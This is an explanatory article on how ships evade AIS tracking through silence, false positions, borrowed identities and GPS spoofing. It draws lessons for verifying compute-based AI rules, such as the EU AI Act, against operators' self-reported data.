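# Falsified monitoring data: what ship tracking shows about verifying rules on AI

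## Who supplies the data that monitors depend on?

Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, speed and course by radio to anyone in range. The system exists to prevent collisions, but coastguards, sanctions investigators and journalists now also use the broadcasts to work out where ships have been and whether they followed the rules. Because the broadcasts come from equipment on board, a crew with something to hide can switch the equipment off or send a false position, and some crews do.

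Rules on artificial intelligence face the same difficulty. Researchers and governments have proposed limits and compulsory tests for the most powerful AI systems, but limits do little if nobody can check them. Most of the facts to check, such as how much computing went into a system, are in the records of the company that built it. In both fields, the operator runs the ship, the chips or the data centre, and the verifier checks that the operator keeps the rules. Data from equipment that the operator controls are self-reported data, while a source that the operator does not run, such as a radar satellite, is an independent sensor. Shipping has two decades of experience with rules that rely on self-reported data, while AI has very little.

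### What a ship sends

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the AIS requirement in 2000 as part of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. It took full effect at the end of 2004. According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, the requirement covers ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, not its weight. The country that registers a ship may exempt it in certain cases.

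The officer on the bridge benefits immediately from other ships' data. The US Coast Guard's *Automatic Identification System (AIS) Overview* describes a display that marks every significant ship within radio range and gives its name, course and speed, how close it will come and when. Crews using the display have good reason to be honest themselves, since broadcasting a false position in a busy strait endangers their own ship. The IMO never meant the data as a public record. In 2004 its safety committee condemned the publication of ships' AIS data on the web as a danger to ships and ports.

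A ship under way sends a position report every 2 to 10 seconds, and a ship at anchor sends one every three minutes. The US Coast Guard's *Class A AIS Position Report (Messages 1, 2, and 3)* lists the contents of each 168-bit report, which include the ship's identity number (the Maritime Mobile Service Identity, or MMSI), latitude and longitude, speed, course, heading, rate of turn and a status such as "at anchor". The format gives position in units of a ten-thousandth of a minute of arc, or about 18 centimetres of latitude, but the position itself may be less accurate. A one-bit flag, also supplied by the ship's equipment, indicates whether it is accurate to within ten metres. A longer message every six minutes adds the ship's name, type, size, draught and destination.

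All but three of the message's 168 bits are in use, and none holds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Signatures are the usual way to authenticate a message, which means checking that it came from the sender it names. Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues explain in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) that the sender can write the MMSI field, so any AIS unit, or a general-purpose radio under software control, can transmit under any ship's number and give false coordinates. They add that the sender cannot edit the faint imprint that the transmitter's own electronics leave on its signal.

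The IMO's *Sub-Committee on Navigation, Communications and Search and Rescue (NCSR), 10th session* (2023) records that the organization invited the bodies that write the AIS specifications to review them with a view to preventing spoofing. In May 2026 the IMO also allowed ships to use a successor, the VHF data exchange system (VDES), which authenticates messages. The new rules should enter into force on 1 January 2028, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. However, carrying VDES in place of AIS will be voluntary, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111*, so ships can keep the unauthenticated system. Even if every ship carried VDES, it would only partly solve the problem, because a signature ties a message to the holder of a key but doesn't show that the coordinates in the message are true.

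### The path of one position report

A ship's position report starts with signals from GPS satellites, which a receiver on board uses to calculate where the ship is. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, 2026) measured interference with ships' positions around the world. They note that civilian GPS signals typically carry neither encryption nor authentication. Somebody with a transmitter nearby can therefore broadcast a stronger counterfeit signal, and every receiver within reach will compute a wrong position. This is called GPS spoofing, and the crews are its victims. The 75,000-ton container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after such an incident and was stuck for more than five weeks.

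The GPS receiver sends the ship's position to the AIS unit. The US Coast Guard's *How AIS Works* describes the receiver as either built into the unit or connected to it by a standard marine data link. The operator controls both devices and the link between them, so the ship can broadcast a wrong position even when the receiver computes the right one. Raymaker and colleagues use the term self-spoofing for this kind of falsification by the operator.

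The unit then transmits unless someone has switched it off. Doing so deliberately is called disabling. SOLAS requires ships to keep AIS running at all times, except where international rules protect navigational information, and the IMO's 2026 text applies the same duty and exception to VDES. The Government of Canada's *Section 3. Which Ships use the Automatic Identification System?* warns mariners that other vessels may have their transponders off based on the master's professional judgement, which IMO guidelines allow, so a silent ship is not automatically in breach.

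Reports can also get lost in reception, usually through nobody's fault. The signal typically carries about 20 nautical miles at sea, depending on the height of the antenna. Ships share two radio channels by taking turns in 4,500 time slots a minute, and when the channels are too crowded, the most distant ships drop out first. This works for an officer watching for nearby ships, but not for a monitor on a distant coast. Satellites cover the open ocean. Ships send them a shorter, 96-bit message that gives the position only to a tenth of a minute (about 185 metres) and has no time stamp, so the receiving system has to add the time.

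An AIS gap, a period in which no AIS messages arrive from a ship, is hard to interpret because it looks the same whatever the cause. The ship may be out of range, the receiver may be overloaded, the unit may be broken, or the master may have switched it off, either for safety or to hide the ship's movements.

Companies such as Spire Global then gather the messages from satellites and ground stations and sell the combined feed. Raymaker and colleagues used a Spire feed that ran from late November 2024 to early February 2025 and held 379,416 distinct vessels, only 125,569 of which appeared in both December and January. Before analysing it, they removed duplicate reports, dropped vessels that never moved more than half a kilometre, and treated each MMSI as one vessel. These choices are sensible, but they affect the results. For example, two ships using the same MMSI appear as a single ship with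 a very strange route.

Each report gives the analyst an identity, a time and a pair of coordinates, whether the ship is reporting honestly, is under GPS spoofing or is spoofing its own position. Raymaker and colleagues note that the data show where vessels report themselves to be, and that nobody has independently verified the locations.

### Chips, compute and data centres

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them. Training builds or changes a model by processing enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjusting the weights bit by bit until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. A company might train a model over a few months and then run inference for millions of customers for a year.

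Both kinds of work run on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Compute is the amount of calculation these chips do, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one multiplication or addition of two numbers. A cluster is a set of chips that one owner controls and that can work together. A data centre is a building that may hold several clusters.

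Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at top speed. Three thousand of them running at full speed for 90 days would perform about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs get much less than full speed out of their chips, so about 10^25 is more realistic. European law also uses this number.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mainly by people from the research institute RAND, explains why a verifier would count compute rather than AI's other ingredients. Electricity has too many other uses for its consumption to reveal much. Algorithms and data take up almost no physical space, so they are easy to move and hide. Chips are physical, AI on the largest scale needs thousands of them, and they come from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Taiwanese company,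 TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and that a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

### Four things a verifier must establish

Baker and colleagues set out what it would take to verify a rule on large-scale AI, by which they mean work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Their starting point is a declaration. Whoever owns or uses that much compute would have to report, confidentially, which clusters they own and what they use them for. The verifier's job is to find out whether the declarations are correct and whether anything is missing from them. This breaks down into four tasks:

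1. Check that the declared models and outputs were produced as declared.
2. Check that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rule requires.
3. Check that all large-scale use of known data centres is accounted for.
4. Check that no large data centre, or large scattered collection of chips, is hidden.

Suppose a company declares that it trained a model on a certain dataset over 80 days, using half the capacity of one data centre. The verifier's first task is to check whether that training run happened, with that data and that amount of compute. The second is to test the model, perhaps for the ability to help someone make a weapon. The third is to find out what the other half of the chips were doing during those 80 days. The fourth is to look for a second data centre that the company did not declare.

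The second task is needed because an operator can truthfully declare a use that breaks the rule, just as a tanker can accurately broadcast its arrival at a port under embargo. The scheme's logic is that if all declared use is compliant and no large-scale use goes undeclared, then all large-scale use is compliant.

For the first task, the developer holds nearly all the records. Baker and colleagues propose that declarations include model weights, training and usage data, training code, intermediate results of computations and figures on how heavily the hardware was used. A verifier who checks one of these against another is mostly comparing the developer's own files with each other. The verifier can rerun parts of the work, but on inputs that the developer supplied.

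For the second task, the verifier can run the tests itself instead of relying on the company's results, but it still depends on the developer to hand over the right model. If the developer hands over the wrong one, the result will be accurate for that model but irrelevant to the one the verifier meant to test.

The records for the third task (job schedules, hours of use and power readings) belong to whoever runs the data centre. Many developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, which has its own account of what they used. Baker and colleagues suggest that a provider could reasonably be expected to spot violations on its own machines sooner than an international verifier would, and to report them. When a developer owns its data centres, both accounts come from the same company.

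The operator's own records are useless for the fourth task, because an operator who hides a data centre won't declare it. Koopmanschap and Barten mention other sources of evidence, such as sales records, public documents, building permits and whistleblowers, as well as signs visible or measurable from outside, such as cooling equipment and power use. The verifier therefore depends less on the operator's word for this task than for any other, even though it seems the most hopeless at first.

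Secrecy makes the problem worse. Baker and colleagues observe that a data centre's location is not very sensitive, and that the United States and the Soviet Union once told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Model weights and algorithms are more sensitive, because anyone who copies them gets most of what the company spent its money on. Baker and colleagues want declarations about these to pass through technology that lets a verifier run agreed checks without seeing the contents. Until that technology is good enough, the records a verifier most needs for the first two tasks are the ones an operator has the best excuse to withhold.

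All four tasks have to work, because an operator who wants to cheat will target the check least likely to catch it. The whole scheme's chance of detecting a violation is therefore roughly that of its weakest task. If three tasks would each catch a violation nine times in ten and the fourth only three times in ten, the scheme catches a determined cheat about three times in ten. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this rule of thumb does not cover an operator who splits a violation into small pieces, with some unreported work in a known data centre and some in an unknown one. They suggest a margin, such as setting the limit for each task at half the overall limit. To strengthen every task at once, they propose six largely independent layers of verification, ranging from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff.

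### Reporting duties in December 2026

Existing law covers only a small part of this. The most developed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the EU's AI Office treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP, combined with the ability to generate language, images or video, as the sign of such a model. Heavier duties begin at 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the official text as of July 2026, a model above that threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the authorities. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk by its own decision, and it can change the threshold.

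Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments.

The EU has some means of checking what a company tells it. Since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*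 that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers (companies that build on someone else's model), so it can hear from people outside the model company's management.

The United States requires less reporting. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and about very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A federal framework from June 2026 gives the government early access to the strongest models, but it is voluntary. Since January 2026, California law has required developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to publish information about those models and report serious safety incidents to the state.

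These duties relate to the first two of the four tasks. They apply to particular models, and whether a model is covered depends on a figure that starts as the developer's own count. None of them requires a data centre to account for all the work its chips have done, or requires anyone to search for undeclared data centres.

### Shipping evasions and their AI counterparts

Each of the main ways to mislead a monitor at sea has a rough equivalent in AI. The comparison is weakest for ships that stop transmitting. Such a ship has usually sent earlier reports, so a monitor can notice the gap, but a data centre that was never declared leaves no gap.

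| At sea | In AI | Task it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Silence: the ship stops transmitting | An undeclared data centre | 4: no large data centre is hidden |
| A false position: the ship reports that it is somewhere else | A false workload report: the chips did different work from the work declared | 1 and 3: models are produced as declared, and all use is accounted for |
| A borrowed identity: the ship transmits under another vessel's number | A substituted model: the verifier tests one model while customers or staff use another | 1 and 2: the test is sound, but the model is the wrong one |

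## How do ships hide from the tracking system or deceive it?

When a ship vanishes from a tracking map or appears somewhere it could not be, there are four likely explanations: disabled tracking, self-spoofing (the ship falsifies its own position), GPS spoofing by an outsider, or a false identity (the ship broadcasts as another vessel). An analyst with only the map often can't tell which one occurred, but each interferes with the position report at a different point and benefits different people.

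| | Where the report goes wrong | What an observer sees | Who has a motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling | The AIS unit sends nothing | A track that stops and resumes later, perhaps far away | Smugglers and illegal fishers, but also crews who fear attack |
| Self-spoofing of position | The AIS unit sends coordinates that the ship's real position did not produce | Ordinary reports from a place where the ship is not | Ships with sanctioned cargo, and ships hiding from drones |
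| False or exchanged identity | The name and number in the message are wrong | A real vessel in its real position, under the wrong name | Ships on a sanctions list or at risk of boarding |
| GPS spoofing | The satellite signal is false before the ship's receiver uses it | Many unrelated ships in impossible places at once | Armed forces, and states that want to hide shipping |

### Silence

Disabling the transponder is the simplest method and the easiest to notice. The tanker *Canara*, which the US Treasury sanctioned in early January 2025, did this to hide a transfer of oil. It loaded the oil in Murmansk, in the Russian Arctic, and sailed through the Red Sea to the Arabian coast. Lloyd's List's *Advanced spoofing hides Russian oil transfers in Gulf of Oman* reports that the ship stopped transmitting off Oman on 29 May and stayed silent for just over 16 days. SynMax Intelligence, a US tracking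 firm, found that it met another tanker, the *Vernal*, north of Muscat on 13 and 14 June and transferred its cargo. The oil ended up in India.

Such ship-to-ship transfers let a tanker on a sanctions list pass its oil to an unlisted tanker, which can then deliver it to India or China. The sanctioned tanker also gets back to Russia sooner for another load. An analyst who finds a 16-day gap in a ship's tracking data doesn't know where the ship went, but does know which ship and which dates to investigate.

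Fishing boats have also hidden by switching off their transmitters. In 2019 the South Korean-flagged *Oyang 77* did this after entering the waters where Argentina controls fishing, then caught more than 310,000 pounds of seafood, according to an article from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, a US-based research and publishing group.

### False positions

The *Vernal* was falsifying its own AIS data during the days when the *Canara* was silent. In an earlier transfer between another pair of tankers, both ships had falsified their data. The *Rozmarine* left Murmansk on 28 January 2025 with 738,000 barrels of crude, two weeks after the United States sanctioned the ship. It entered the Gulf of Aden on 18 February, and within days it was broadcasting a false track that showed a normal voyage towards the Gulf of Oman and then a turn back. Analysts at the energy data firm Vortexa concluded that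 the ship was meeting the tanker *Prisma*, which was reporting at the time that it was manoeuvring off southern Oman. The *Prisma* delivered the cargo to Lanshan in China at the end of March.

A false track can also give a cargo a false origin. US sanctions cover Iranian oil but not Iraqi oil, so a seller of Iranian oil gains by making it look Iraqi. A buyer or bank that wants to check the origin will look up where the tanker has been. Sellers of Iranian gas to Bangladesh use forged Iraqi papers. Lloyd's List's *Fake AIS trails and forged Iraqi documents underpin Iranian gas exports* describes small gas carriers that fake calls at Iraqi export terminals to match those papers.

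Khor al Zubair, an Iraqi port near the head of the Persian Gulf, is the busiest place for these phantom visits. In December 2025 the United States sanctioned 29 tankers. At least 14 of them had sent false tracks in the first half of that year, according to Lloyd's List's *Fake Iraq callers sanctioned in latest US targeting of Iran’s ‘shadow fleet’*. *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* (2026) says the tracks showed the tankers calling at Khor al Zubair. Its publisher, Lloyd's List Intelligence, sells shipping data and shares an owner with the newspaper Lloyd's List. The report adds that ships, mostly smaller tankers, commonly use the method in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman to hide that they loaded cargo in Iran.

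The 14 belonged to a much larger group. Lloyd's List's *Origin unknown* counted 92 suspected ships and nearly 400 probably false voyages to the port between January and May 2025. The suspected ships were on average five years older than the others. Lloyd's List's *US continues crackdown on Iran-Iraq oil blending in fresh sanctions* counted more than 920 voyages to the port in the AIS data for the first half of 2025. Its analysts compared the data with satellite images and judged that nearly half of these voyages had never taken place.

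Events there in 2026 show how much this method depends on other ships, since a false arrival is convincing when dozens of real tankers are arriving too. Veith Huesmann, chief analyst of the International Union of Marine Insurance, counts between 45 and 78 falsified voyages a month for over a year, about 45 percent of all reported calls (Huesmann 2026, *Stats Snacks*). In March 2026 Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed and began attacking ships. Real traffic collapsed, and only six false voyages appeared that month. From April the count recovered to between 20 and 26 a month, and the false share of reported calls rose to 57 percent.

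In Huesmann's figures, the number of false voyages fell by more than half, and their share rose only because real voyages fell by an even larger proportion. These figures don't quite support his conclusion that deceptive traffic does not decline when legitimate traffic does. His advice to insurers still holds, since a port call in the data is no longer good evidence that a ship called at the port.

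Other false positions are much cruder. On 27 August 2026 the Russian-flagged tanker *Pirop* broadcast two positions at once, one near the Bosporus and one about 800 kilometres away along the Turkish coast. The Financial Times reported the case in October. According to a summary of its report in FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026), Turkey requires ships passing through the strait to transmit their positions, so some tankers briefly switched on their transmitters to send their true position while the false broadcast continued.

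The *Pirop* was not alone. h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026), a Ukrainian digest of the same investigation, reports that Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London found at least 12 sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea sending false coordinates. Six of them showed two positions at the same time. Ollie Ballinger, an expert on tracking the shadow fleet, said the tankers were using identical devices to broadcast frozen coordinates, as Teraz.sk's *Tankery tieňovej flotily údajne falšujú údaje AIS o svojej polohe* (2026) also reports. Even a ship at anchor moves a little with the waves and current, so its coordinates keep changing slightly. The tankers' coordinates did not change at all, and they had all frozen at 08:13 Coordinated Universal Time. A faulty receiver might freeze one ship's position, but a dozen are very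 unlikely to fail in the same minute. Ballinger inferred that someone had organised the scheme.

Showing a ship in two places at once is unlikely to fool a bank or a sanctions inspector, because anyone who looks the ship up sees that something is wrong. The tactic makes more sense as a defence against attack, if it leaves an attacker unsure which position to believe. Most of these tankers carried nets or metal frames against drones, and Ukraine said in late September that it had struck more than 300 Russian vessels in 11 weeks. Bridget Diakun of Lloyd's List Intelligence said the behaviour was new among sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea. She thought it was probably part of a Russian effort to protect its ships from both Ukrainian attacks and tougher European enforcement.

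### Borrowed and exchanged identities

A ship can also report its true position under a false identity. Besides the MMSI, some AIS messages carry the ship's IMO number, which is meant to stay with the hull for life. Many sanctions checks start from the IMO number, so a ship that broadcasts one with no link to sanctions passes them.

The National (2026) reported that in March 2026 a ship passed through the Strait of Hormuz using the identification number of the *Jamal*, a gas carrier scrapped the year before. An analyst told the newspaper that a gas carrier's number will pass most automated checks without human review if it is not on a sanctions list. Analysts call ships that use the identities of scrapped vessels zombie ships. The National traces them to Venezuelan oil shipments in April 2025, but the Irregular Warfare Initiative's article describes an earlier case, in which the identity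 of a ship scrapped in April 2022 reappeared at sea two months later. Lloyd's List Intelligence has also found tankers using invented numbers, the numbers of ships still in service and, recently, the numbers of ships still under construction.

Two ships can also temporarily trade identities, a manoeuvre analysts call a handshake. The i Paper reported in September 2026 that tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil were doing this with fishing boats around the British Isles. *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Waters* (2026), FleetLeaks' republication of the account, describes a tanker drifting towards a fishing vessel, crossing paths with it and then parting, after which each ship appears on tracking screens as the other. Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, told the i Paper that the pair often meet again later to swap back.

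The crews want to avoid being boarded. Gonzalo Saiz Erausquin, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, said that tankers had moved from the English Channel to a route north of Scotland and west of Ireland, and that falsified AIS data had increased there too. RUSI lists his comment on its site under *The imitation game* (2026). The i Paper inferred that Russia may be directing a second fleet of fishing trawlers, because both vessels have to agree to a swap. This is a guess, and even law enforcement agencies do not know who commands the smaller boats. FleetLeaks also does not name any ships or give a count, so there is better evidence for the practice than for its scale.

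According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's article, the tanker *Giessel* swapped identities with a slightly smaller vessel in the Gulf of Oman on 26 April 2020. The real *Giessel* probably went to an Iranian port and loaded crude while the other ship stayed put and broadcast as the *Giessel*. The ships then met again and swapped back. The *Giessel*'s track was continuous and showed no trip to Iran, but the ship now sat as low in the water as a fully loaded tanker.

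### False signals from outside

GPS spoofing can help smugglers as well as mislead honest crews. According to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, Ukrainian Navy spokesman Dmytro Pletenchuk said on television that Russia had first tried this in the eastern Black Sea, partly to confuse Ukrainian monitoring and partly to protect tankers carrying sanctioned oil. Pletenchuk speaks for one side in the war, so his account of Russia's aims needs caution, but the effect he describes is plausible. If every ship in an area reports a false position, a smuggling ship there is hidden too, without its crew touching any equipment, and an investigator can't blame the crew for the false data.

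An outsider can also send false AIS messages in a ship's name without involving the ship. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's article describes how the researcher Mario Balduzzi made a US-flagged vessel, the *Eleanor Gordon*, appear in the middle of Dallas, Texas. It also mentions two NATO warships that appeared in AIS data off Sevastopol, probably through Russian action. In early November 2025, according to heise online's *Russian shadow fleet*, thousands of ships appeared in the Baltic on tracking sites within minutes, including supposed warships and vessels scrapped long before. A state could use a forged track to accuse an innocent ship of entering its waters.

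### From silence to plausible tracks

Most people who follow sanctioned oil say that crews used to switch AIS off, but that once banks, insurers and governments learned to look for gaps, evaders began to fill them with invented voyages. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's article, which covers events up to 2023, tracking services can easily find a gap, and a gap puts the ship under scrutiny. Tallis told its author that appearing to do lawful business somewhere else "reduces scrutiny on you".

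Compliance rules also give ships a reason to send false positions rather than switch off AIS. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) treats disabled and manipulated AIS data alike as warning signs of sanctions evasion. But a bank's software can find a gap by measuring the time between messages, while it can flag a false track only if something reveals that the track is false. An analyst at SynMax told Lloyd's List that sophisticated spoofing can look completely normal "even to the trained eye". If this account is right, a verifier of AI rules who penalises missing records also gives operators a reason to supply false ones.

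The evidence on spoofing is uneven, partly because much of it comes from firms that sell tracking. Lloyd's List Intelligence reported a marked rise in spoofing during 2025 in a blog post that ends by inviting readers to request a product demonstration. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's article relies on the tracking firms Windward and Spire Maritime, and Lloyd's List's report on the Gulf of Oman quotes Vortexa, SynMax and Signal. All these firms profit if customers believe that deception is growing and that simple checks no longer work. They have the best data and may still be right, but a firm that improves its software will find more spoofing even if ships do no more of it. Lloyd's List Intelligence has rerun 24 months of data through its improved tools, which helps correct for this, but its post gives no yearly totals to compare.

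Sources with less commercial interest confirm that ships broadcast false tracks, some of them elaborate. The non-profit SkyTruth (2023) found four tankers that broadcast detailed false tracks in the western Black Sea in February 2023 while they were hundreds of miles away. The New York Times followed three tankers that broadcast false positions west of Japan on at least 13 voyages while they were at Russian terminals and carrying oil to China, according to the text of its investigation on the forum Defence Hub.

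In July 2025, Iraq's state oil marketer, SOMO, also named tankers that it suspected of AIS spoofing, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported in Marine Link's *Iraq Identifies Tankers Spoofing to Conceal Their Location* (2025). The tankers were not on SOMO's own loading schedules, which it could check without a tracking firm. But SOMO suspected them of loading illegally in Iraqi ports, whereas Lloyd's List analyzed ships that had never been there. The letter therefore supports the claim that tankers in this trade falsify their data, but it doesn't confirm the count of phantom voyages.

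One large analysis suggests that crews still hide by switching off AIS. Journalists from NDR, WDR, Süddeutsche Zeitung and partner organisations used data from the non-profit Global Fishing Watch to examine almost 1,400 ships that Western authorities link to Russia. They counted AIS gaps between January 2020 and September 2025 that lasted more than eight hours or covered more than 200 kilometres. Such gaps became more than twice as frequent after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, heise online reports. In the Baltic they rose from a few hundred in 2022 to several thousand a year.

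The journalists counted gaps in the tracking data, and not all of these come from the manipulation described in the headline. Bad weather and patchy satellite coverage cause some gaps, although experts told the journalists that these factors could not explain the increase. Interference with satellite navigation has also become more complex in the south-eastern Baltic, and jamming can leave an AIS unit with no position to report.

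Evaders probably now use false tracks as well as gaps in transmission, and they seem to choose between the two by place and purpose. A false port call suits a tanker that must later show a buyer where its cargo came from, while a tanker already on a sanctions list, like the *Canara*, has less reputation to protect and may just stop transmitting. Scrutiny could plausibly have caused the move to false tracks, but this explanation rests on analysts' judgement. Testing it would require counting gaps and false tracks for the same ships over the same years, which none of these sources does.

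### Innocent reasons, and the problem of intent

Many ships stop transmitting for reasons unrelated to breaking rules. In waters with pirates, a master may switch off AIS because pirates can receive the signal too. A fishing crew may do the same to keep competitors from finding a good spot. Transmitters also break down.

Ships have stronger reasons to switch off AIS in wartime. In March 2026 the Greek shipowner George Prokopiou sent at least five tankers through the Strait of Hormuz with AIS off while Iran was threatening ships there. FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026), taken from the Italian site Blueconomy, treats this as partly justified. It also calls the decision commercially astute because freight rates were soaring. By 2 March the largest tankers were earning $400,000 a day on the route from the Gulf of Mexico to China.

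Tankers bound for the Russian port of Novorossiysk have added mentions of Chevron, Shell or Kazakh crude to their AIS messages in the hope that Ukrainian drones will not attack them, according to Lloyd's List's *Tankers signal oil majors in AIS messages to avoid Ukrainian drone attacks*. Recent attacks suggest this gives little protection. Some of these messages may well be true, since Novorossiysk also exports Kazakh oil.

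Other ships change their route, or appear to. *Russian Oil Tankers Cleave to Turkish Coast to Cut Drone Risks* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Bloomberg saw at least two tankers from Novorossiysk following the Georgian and Turkish coasts to the Bosporus instead of crossing the Black Sea directly, a detour of about 350 miles. The article notes that the tankers might have been sending false positions, so the tracks could show either a real detour to avoid drones or a false route meant to mislead them.

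In these cases, it is hard to prove why a crew did something, even when it is clear what they did. *THE SHADOW FLEET* (Beefeater Fella, 2026) explains that IMO resolution A.1192(33) describes the shadow fleet as including ships that conceal their movements by switching off tracking "without a legitimate safety or security reason", and that the resolution warns that an AIS gap alone does not prove illegality. An investigator who finds a gap must therefore also show that the master had no good reason for it. A crew carrying sanctioned Russian oil across the Black Sea in 2026 has reason to turn off its transmitter both to avoid drones and to hide from inspectors.

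Elaborate deceptions are harder to excuse. Fear of drones might explain why a ship's reported position froze off the Turkish coast, but not an invented visit to an Iraqi port backed by forged papers, or two ships that swap identities at sea and later swap back. A crew that broadcasts a convincing false track instead of going silent attracts less attention, but it loses its best excuse if it is caught.

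## How do analysts recognise evasion in the tracking data itself?

When a crew switches off its transmitter, the ship's track has a gap. If the crew invents a position instead, the track may show a movement no ship could make. Analysts can look for both signs using only AIS messages. But ordinary faults produce these signs far more often than evaders do, so most of the work is ruling out those faults.

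### Which gaps are deliberate?

In *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems*, Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018) wrote that a key issue is telling deliberate gaps in transmission from those caused by crowded channels or poor equipment. An analyst who treated every gap as suspicious would mostly flag ships that had only lost reception.

Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, set out to find the deliberate gaps among fishing boats. They used data from Global Fishing Watch for 2017 to 2019, which included more than 3.7 billion messages from fishing vessels. They began by dropping the gaps they had little hope of explaining, and kept a gap only if it met three conditions:

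1. It began more than 50 nautical miles from shore.
2. It lasted at least 12 hours.
3. It began in an area where satellites normally pick up more than 10 positions per ship per day.

Global Fishing Watch's *Gaps*, the documentation for its gap data, explains the first two conditions. More than 99 percent of the messages that its land stations receive come from within 50 nautical miles of the coast. Satellites receive messages less reliably there, because signals from many ships collide. A ship can therefore drop out of the data by sailing out of range of a land station into water that satellites cover badly. The 12-hour minimum allows for the satellites' orbits, which make the number overhead vary greatly from hour to hour. A six-hour gap may only mean that few satellites passed.

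A fourth rule is that satellites must have received at least 14 positions from the ship in the 12 hours before the gap. That many positions show that the transmitter was working and reception was good, so 12 hours of silence straight afterwards needs some other explanation. If satellites received only two, the ship may have a weak transmitter, and an analyst can infer very little from its silence.

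Welch and colleagues chose a minimum of 14 messages after testing a range of minimum counts over several periods before the gap. They scored each version against gaps already labelled as deliberate or not, using data from another satellite company, exactEarth. In that test, the rule they chose wrongly flagged 3.72 percent of the gaps that were not deliberate, and 86 percent of the gaps it flagged were deliberate.

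These conditions make the alarms more reliable but exclude a lot of sea. A tanker's secret port call, for example, takes place entirely inside the 50-mile band. Global Fishing Watch says its filters "are not perfect" and suggests that analysts might relax some of them, such as the distance from shore, if they can accept less certain results.

The method found 55,368 suspected disabling events by 5,269 vessels from 101 flag states. More than 40 percent of the fishing vessels in the waters studied had at least one. These events hid between 3.2 and 6.0 percent of the vessels' time at sea. The upper figure is more than 4.9 million hours, and the lower figure counts at most two weeks of any gap.

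| Fishing method | Suspected disabling events | Share of time at sea hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tuna purse seines (nets drawn closed around a school) | 8,620 | 10.7–20.6% |
| Squid jigging (lines with lures) | 16,021 | 5.0–7.2% |
| Trawling | 7,913 | 3.5–5.0% |
| Drifting longlines | 18,641 | 2.0–4.6% |
| Other methods | 4,173 | 2.0–4.0% |
| All | 55,368 | 3.2–6.0% |

Chinese vessels lost the most hours to suspected disabling, but Spanish vessels lost the largest share of their time, up to 14 percent. These comparisons cover only boats that carry AIS, so a fleet that never installed it would have no gaps. Welch and colleagues note that boats from richer countries are more likely to have it.

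### What predicts disabling

Welch and colleagues then asked why crews disable tracking in some places and not in others. They divided the ocean into grid cells and compared cells that had at least one disabling event with an equal number that had fishing but no disabling. They trained boosted regression trees, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, to tell the two groups apart using eight features of each place, such as its distance from shore. On data held back from training, the models separated the groups well, with an average score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

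The most useful feature overall was the presence of refrigerated cargo ships that were loitering, a sign that they may be taking on catch from fishing boats. Such transfers at sea are often legal, but they also let a crew mix illegal fish into a lawful cargo. Loitering had a relative importance of 49 percent in the general model and 37 percent in the model for squid boats. These percentages measure how much each model relied on the feature, not the share of disabling events that involved a transfer. More direct evidence is that more than half of the squid boats' disabling events took place close enough to a loitering cargo ship for a transfer to be possible.

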